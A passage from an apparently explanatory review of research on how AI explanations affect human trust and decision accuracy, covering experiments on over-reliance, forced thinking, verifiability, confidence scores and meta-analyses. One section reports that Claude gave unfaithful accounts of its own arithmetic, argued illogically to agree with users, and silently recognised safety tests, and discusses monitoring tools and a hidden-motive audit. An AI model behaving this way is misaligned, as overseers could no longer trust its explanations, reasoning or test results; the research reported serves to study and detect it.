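| Answer and an expert's written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who read the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to score higher than the AI's 60%. But in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where members of the public judged photos of moles, written explanations increased the harm from wrong predictions.

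The difference may be that everything needed to check a logical argument is in the question. Without any medical knowledge, a reader can compare each step with the original wording and find the one that doesn't follow. In the visual puzzles, students had to translate sentences back into shapes, which may have made the text harder to use.

The evidence on correcting mistakes is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Each group had 20 students with four wrong answers each, so the correction rates of 47.5% and 27.5% represent 38 and 22 corrections out of 80. Cohen and colleagues also print the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrections, probably by mistake, so the statistical significance of the correction result is unclear. Mistakes on other logic questions might also be harder to spot.

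Quiz players also seem to have benefited from explanations they could check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, each team gave an answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% for the teams' first answers to 81.7% for their final answers.

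For one question, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so a player could work out that the answer was element 7, nitrogen, and ignore the confidence scores. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept its answer.

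Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so the citations may not have caused the change. AIs that cited clues may have been better in other ways, or may have been answering easier questions. A researcher who watched recordings of the games attributed only 4.4% of the teams' decisions about revising their answers to explanations, and 54.8% to agreement between the AIs.

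The features that persuaded players were not always the best signs of a correct answer. Gor and colleagues tested how well single features of an explanation predicted whether the AI was correct and whether players chose its answer. A language model's rating of how well the explanation reflected the question predicted correctness 76% of the time. The presence of quotations predicted players' choices 70% of the time but was not among the best predictors of correctness. Only the use of evidence from the question ranked highly for both. Adding quotations to every explanation might therefore make an AI more persuasive without helping people judge its answers.

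### Why a good reason may not be the real one

An AI's explanation may be well argued and still not describe how the AI reached its answer. A language model generates an explanation as it does any other text, one likely word at a time. Because it has learned from many human explanations, it can produce a plausible reason without any record of the calculations behind its answer.

According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, researchers at Anthropic found that its model Claude did simple arithmetic by running an approximate calculation and a precise one in parallel, but described a different method. The researchers also found that Claude could produce plausible but illogical arguments to agree with a user. Claude's explanation of its arithmetic could still help a student learn to add, but it would mislead an engineer trying to find out why the model sometimes adds wrongly.

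Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something important. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. In 16% of cases, a tool that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model had recognised the situation as a test, although its written reasoning never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

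These figures are rough estimates because they depend on a tool that makes mistakes. Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

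### Turning internal activity into text

The tool Anthropic used, a natural language autoencoder, is meant to describe what is happening inside a model instead of asking the model for a reason. At each step, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations. One copy of the model turns these numbers into a written description. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Anthropic trains the two copies together to bring the reconstruction closer to the original.

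Reconstructing activations from a description that contains nothing about them would be very difficult, so reconstruction is a stronger check than whether the text sounds reasonable, though it is not a direct test of truth. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative during training.

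The descriptions sometimes invent details. One wrongly stated that a conversation contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A reader can catch that mistake by checking the conversation, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them with other methods.

Anthropic also tested whether the tool could expose a hidden motive in a model trained to have one. The motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated auditors tried to identify the motive without seeing the training data that produced it. Even with the tool, they succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it.

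According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Their effect on human trust appears to be unmeasured. The tests Anthropic describes cover what the tools can reveal, not whether reading the descriptions makes people trust a model more or judge better when to trust it. The finding that fluent explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy is a good reason to test these effects before showing the descriptions to ordinary users.

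### What text adds to a chart and what it hides

Suppose the hot, vibrating machine from the earlier SHAP example also has fresh oil, which lowers its predicted risk of failure from 60% to 45%. A written summary might read, "This machine may fail because it is hot and vibrating strongly."

An operator can understand this sentence without knowing what a SHAP value is, and can learn from it which readings to look at. The sentence could also include information that the chart lacks, such as which part usually causes this kind of vibration. That would be useful if true, but it would come from the language model's general knowledge and not from the model that made the prediction.

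The sentence leaves out the oil, so the operator doesn't learn that it lowered the risk. They also can't tell whether "may fail" means 20% or 80%. The word "because" suggests that cooling the machine would make it safer, which may be wrong. An operator can misread a chart in the same way, but the chart shows all three inputs and their sizes, so a colleague can correct the mistake.

Text may be most misleading when the model has learned something false. The participant who saw the spike in income at age 38 could not explain it, which could have prompted them to investigate. A language model describing the same chart might write that people often reach senior positions at about that age. The reader would then have a plausible explanation for a fault in the data, and less reason to look for the fault.

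## When people trust an explained AI too much or too little, and what corrects it

People can accept an AI's wrong answer because the explanation sounds plausible, or reject a right answer because the explanation seems odd. To reduce these mistakes, researchers have made people think before following the AI, made explanations easier to check, warned people about the AI's limits and shown them how confident it is. Reducing one kind of mistake often increases the other, so researchers have to judge each remedy by its effect on both.

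### More acceptance, right or wrong

By 2020, a number of experiments had found that people made better decisions with an explained AI than on their own. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one of them, people looking for fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an explained AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy, even if they accept the answers blindly.

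Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to classify 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer 20 LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME had picked out as most influential. For the LSAT, it was a short argument for the AI's answer, which the researchers adapted from a preparation book when the answer was right and wrote themselves when it was wrong.

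On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. When people also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Explanations made no detectable difference to overall accuracy on book reviews or LSAT questions either.

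On beer reviews and LSAT questions, this lack of change hid two opposite effects. Seeing an explanation made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, so they tended to be more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised participants' accuracy by about 5% compared with showing confidence alone when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed these mistakes and become more careful.

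Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence against the AI's answer whenever the AI's confidence was below about 89%. People then agreed with these uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not detectably improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 uncertain reviews in each set, so people still had to work out which seven answers to reject.

In the beer task, 70% of people who saw highlights chosen by an expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. Someone relying on a survey would therefore have favoured an explanation that did not measurably improve accuracy.

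### Making people think first

People may accept an AI's wrong answers because they treat an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't examine it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine that interrupts quick judgements, for example with a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis.

In the experiment, 199 people looked at photos of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and swap it for one with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

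Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table combines these three kinds of forced thinking, whose effects did not differ detectably.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Explained AI, shown at once | Explained AI, with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
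| Right on meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced their over-reliance on the AI by 16 percentage points, but removed only about half of the harm done by its wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, these people still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion.

Forced thinking didn't raise overall accuracy either. The AI was right on 75% of the meals, and the averages imply that people's accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forced thinking seems to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad. Both groups would have been more accurate overall if they had always followed the AI.

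The benefit was also smaller for the complete swap, where people had to choose the replacement too. They followed wrong advice in 30% of cases when they saw it immediately and in 26% with forced thinking, a difference that could be due to chance.

Forced thinking reduced over-reliance, but it also made the system seem slightly more complex to users, who rated its complexity at 2.95 out of 5 with forced thinking and 2.64 without it. Their ratings were also lower for trust (3.72 versus 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 versus 3.78), but these two differences could be due to chance. People who trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

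Buçinca and colleagues also report that forced thinking helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others. For the complete swap, when the AI was wrong, the share of right answers rose from 2% to 11% in this group and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups improved about equally at choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively.

Whether forced thinking is practical depends on the job. A doctor may be able to wait 30 seconds before seeing a suggested diagnosis, but the Siemens workers spent only about five seconds on each circuit board.

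### Why people skip checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that accepting an AI's answer without checking it can be a sensible way to save effort. A person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. People weigh the effort of each choice against what they expect to gain from it, though not always consciously.

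A simple formula illustrates the argument. Suppose a right answer is worth v, the AI is right with probability p, and checking costs effort worth c but always leads to the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth pv on average, and checking is worth v − c. Checking therefore pays only when

c < (1 − p) × v

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worthwhile as long as the person values the effort at less than 10 cents. If a right answer earns only one cent, the limit drops to 0.2 cents. Checking is also less worthwhile when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit for a 50-cent answer is 0.5 cents.

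An explanation can change this decision by making the AI's answer easier to check, but many explanations don't. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of an AI that estimates the calories in a meal and lists its estimate for each ingredient. Checking the list takes about as much effort as estimating the meal's calories from scratch.

Five studies with 731 people tested the argument, using mazes with four possible exits. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. It explained its answer by highlighting a path to that exit, and the path went through a wall when the answer was wrong.

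In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not detectably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. Following a highlighted path until it hits a wall is much easier than solving a maze that size.

When the explanation described the path in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did without any explanation. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace each step on the maze themselves.

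In another study, 114 people earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when they could earn more, which suggests that some over-reliance comes from having little reason to check. Low pay in other online experiments may therefore make people look more gullible than they would be at work. But an inspector may also have little reason to check if the factory rewards speed.

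Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested a version that made the mistakes obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. This design would be hard to copy in practice because a program that could detect its own mistakes so reliably could correct them before anyone saw them.

The mazes were also unusual because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. When the reason given is true but the answer is wrong, as with the uneven mole in Xu and colleagues' experiment, a person can check the reason and still accept the wrong answer.

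### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the AI's answer. Knowing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. The ideal case is a problem that is slow to solve but quick to check, like a large maze.

The same kind of explanation can pass this test on one question and fail it on another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, an AI can settle the question by highlighting a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says he was born in Ulm. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, which may say that the film was terrible.

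Some explanations also let people check only part of an AI's answer. If the AI's path to an exit goes through a wall, that path is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. A path to one exit also doesn't show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest paths to all three.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people with the explained AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's answer and confidence also outperformed both.

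This pattern may partly reflect how Fok and Weld classified the results, since someone who already knows that an explanation worked may be more inclined to judge it easy to verify. One of the five successes, Feng and Boyd-Graber's quiz experiment, is also open to dispute, because Bansal and colleagues list what appears to be the same experiment as one where people and the AI together did not beat the AI alone.

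Experiments with LSAT questions show how hard it is to tell in advance whether people can verify an explanation. Fok and Weld classify the written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as unverifiable. Yet in Cohen and colleagues' later experiment, students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions scored higher than the AI and caught more of its mistakes. Whether people can verify an explanation may depend on how it is written as well as on the kind of question.

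If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than Rudin's criticism of post hoc explanations suggests. For example, if an engineer reads that an AI raised an alarm because of a loose bolt, and finds the loose bolt, they can fix it even if the AI was responding to something else. But a developer who wants to know whether the AI will work on other machines needs a faithful explanation.

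Many decisions can't be verified when people make them. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant has a steady job, but not that the applicant will repay the loan. An engineer who confirms that a machine is vibrating strongly still can't be sure it will fail on a particular day. An explanation can help them check the facts behind such a forecast, but the forecast stays uncertain.

Letting users ask for more detail could make checking easier. According to Afroogh and colleagues, a review by Hoffman of 34 systems for explaining AI found that interactive explanations contributed most to users' understanding but were underused. Two of Fok and Weld's five successes used interactive explanations, but Fok and Weld warn that these take more time and can reinforce users' existing biases.

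### Biases that single cases do not reveal

Even careful checking can miss a bias if each biased decision looks reasonable. Suppose an inspection AI rejects too many parts from one supplier because that supplier's photos are darker. A heatmap might mark a shadowy edge on each rejected part, and an inspector could easily mistake the shadow for a scratch. The bias would become obvious only when someone compared the rejection rates of different suppliers.

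An explanation can expose a bias if it highlights something obviously wrong, such as a spot outside the lung in Fok and Weld's example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer. But such obvious faults are rare. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI, explanations that highlighted parts of the image did not reliably protect them from its mistakes. Misleading explanations can also increase people's trust in a bad model.

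Developers could instead tell users about the AI's limits before they start. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each person saw 15 skin images, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a heatmap. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

Before the task, one group saw no example predictions. Other groups saw examples where the AI was confident, examples where it was unsure, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo of the same mole could greatly change the AI's output.

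People who were warned about this weakness trusted the predictions about 6 points more, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who had seen no examples. The warning may have made the AI seem better understood or its developers more honest, but the warned group had also seen examples, which could also explain the difference. Their trust did not detectably differ from that of people who saw one of each kind of example without the warning.

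Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration, as the distance between people's ratings and several measures of the AI's performance. The group that received the warning differed from the group that saw no examples on only three of six measures for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. The researchers had predicted that the warning would calibrate trust best and consider that prediction only partly confirmed.

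The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned from the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and which set they saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated. The introduction accounted for about 3%.

However, most of the calibration measures compared people's ratings with the AI's performance on the set they had seen. Even if people had rated every set the same, their calibration would have varied because the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, so people may have noticed little of the difference in the AI's performance.

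The study is also a weak test of warnings as a remedy for bias. Participants learned that the system was generally sensitive to changes in the photo, but they couldn't tell which predictions this affected. They also didn't make any diagnoses, so the study did not measure reliance. With a more specific warning, such as "this system rejects too many parts in dark photos", inspectors would know when to be careful. That might work better, but the developer would have to discover the bias first.

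### Rejecting right answers

Explanations tend to make people accept more of an AI's answers, so they often reduce under-reliance. For example, the Siemens workers overruled far fewer correct predictions when they had a heatmap.

Confidence scores can reduce both kinds of mistake if the AI is right more often when its confidence is high. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI was right on 24 of its 25 most confident answers and on 18 of the other 25. Suppose someone accepts those 25 confident answers and judges the other reviews alone. People working without help were 82% accurate on beer reviews. At that rate, the person would get about 20.5 of the remaining 25 right, for a total of 44.5 out of 50, or 89%.

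People who saw the AI's confidence did score 89% on beer reviews. That doesn't prove they used this strategy, and people may be less accurate than usual on reviews that are difficult for the AI. But the score shows that a single number can be enough to help a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

The confidence score has to be calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The AI's original scores were poorly calibrated, so Bansal and colleagues corrected them using reviews with known answers. A factory could do the same with its own inspection records, but it would need to repeat the correction when its products or cameras changed.

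There is less evidence that showing confidence scores is better than showing the AI's answer alone. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence, so the effect of the score can't be separated from the effect of the answer. In the meal experiment, some people saw a note about the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and this made no detectable difference when added to an explanation. Cohen and colleagues found no detectable gain in accuracy from showing students the AI's probabilities.

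Experience with an AI can make people trust a good system too little, even though it might be expected to correct their trust. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed the work of a simulated AI that drew boxes around objects in photos. Some only reported whether the AI was right, while others also corrected its boxes.

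The people who corrected the boxes trusted the AI less and thought it was less accurate. Telling participants that the AI was learning from their feedback made no detectable difference. Everyone tended to think the AI was getting worse, although its accuracy stayed the same.

The researchers then ran similar experiments in which people adjusted a list of words the AI had used to identify the topic of a text. This time, correcting the list did not reduce trust, and participants thought the AI was improving when it was not. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected a difference because a misplaced box is plainly a mistake, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

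These experiments measured trust and perceived accuracy, so they don't show whether people would reject more correct answers. Still, they suggest a risk for factories that ask inspectors to correct an AI's mistakes. An inspector who fixes boxes all day may remember the mistakes and forget the many boxes that needed no correction.

A record of how often the AI was right could correct that impression. In the speed-dating experiments, outcome feedback raised reliance on the AI more than explanations did. Paper mill operators also said they wanted to see an AI's past accuracy. Participants in Ventura and colleagues' study never learned which predictions were right, which may be why their calibration did not improve over 15 cases.

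### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

Following wrong advice is not always a bad decision. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications that receive the same AI prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a lender who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and over-relied on it once, even though the lender could not have known which borrower would default.

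Fok and Weld therefore prefer to ask whether people followed whichever was more likely to be right given what they knew, their own judgment or the AI's. A person who is right 60% of the time should normally follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong, and overrule it only with good reason to think the case is unusual. Experienced photographers do this when they switch off a camera's automatic exposure in snow, because they know snow can cause it to set the wrong exposure.

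Even perfect reliance does not guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies only 10% of pictures correctly but explains its answers so well that people can always tell when it is right. With its help, someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%, while someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach only 55%, though both relied on the AI perfectly. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should judge people and AI together mainly by the accuracy of their decisions.

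### Explanations compared with the bare answer

Two meta-analyses combined the results of many experiments to measure how explanations affect accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27. Both included only classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is fake, and only experiments that gave different kinds of help to different people.

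The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained AI against AI without an explanation | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If people's scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an explained AI would raise their accuracy by 5 or 6 points compared with no help. Most of that gain would come from the AI's answer, and less than one point from the explanation.

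Schemmer and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of explanations from zero. Haag had far more data for this comparison, from 7,706 people, and found a small benefit. But the benefit was largest in studies with a high risk of bias, where explanations raised accuracy by 0.28 standard deviations. In studies with a low risk, the increase was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero.

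The two analyses also differed in what counted as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as one, while Haag's unexplained AIs included some that showed their confidence. Explanations might therefore have looked slightly more useful in Haag's analysis if every experiment had compared them with an answer alone.

The kind of explanation seems to matter little on average. Haag estimates the effect at 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the AI to answer differently. Only the feature attribution estimate was distinguishable from zero, and the differences between the three could easily be due to chance.

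Explanations can help in some cases and hurt in others even when their average effect is close to zero. Bansal and colleagues found almost no overall change on beer reviews because gains when the AI was right cancelled losses when it was wrong. Neither meta-analysis reports separate results for right and wrong advice, so their averages could include the same kind of cancellation. The effect also varies between studies. Schemmer and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, which ranges from considerable harm to considerable good.

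Haag traces much of this variation to a few unusual results. Removing five of them cut the share of variation due to real differences between studies from 50% to 15% and left the average effect almost unchanged, at 0.10. So most explanations in these experiments seem to have made a similarly small difference. Haag did not sort the experiments by how easily people could check the explanations, which the maze studies suggest matters more than the type of explanation.
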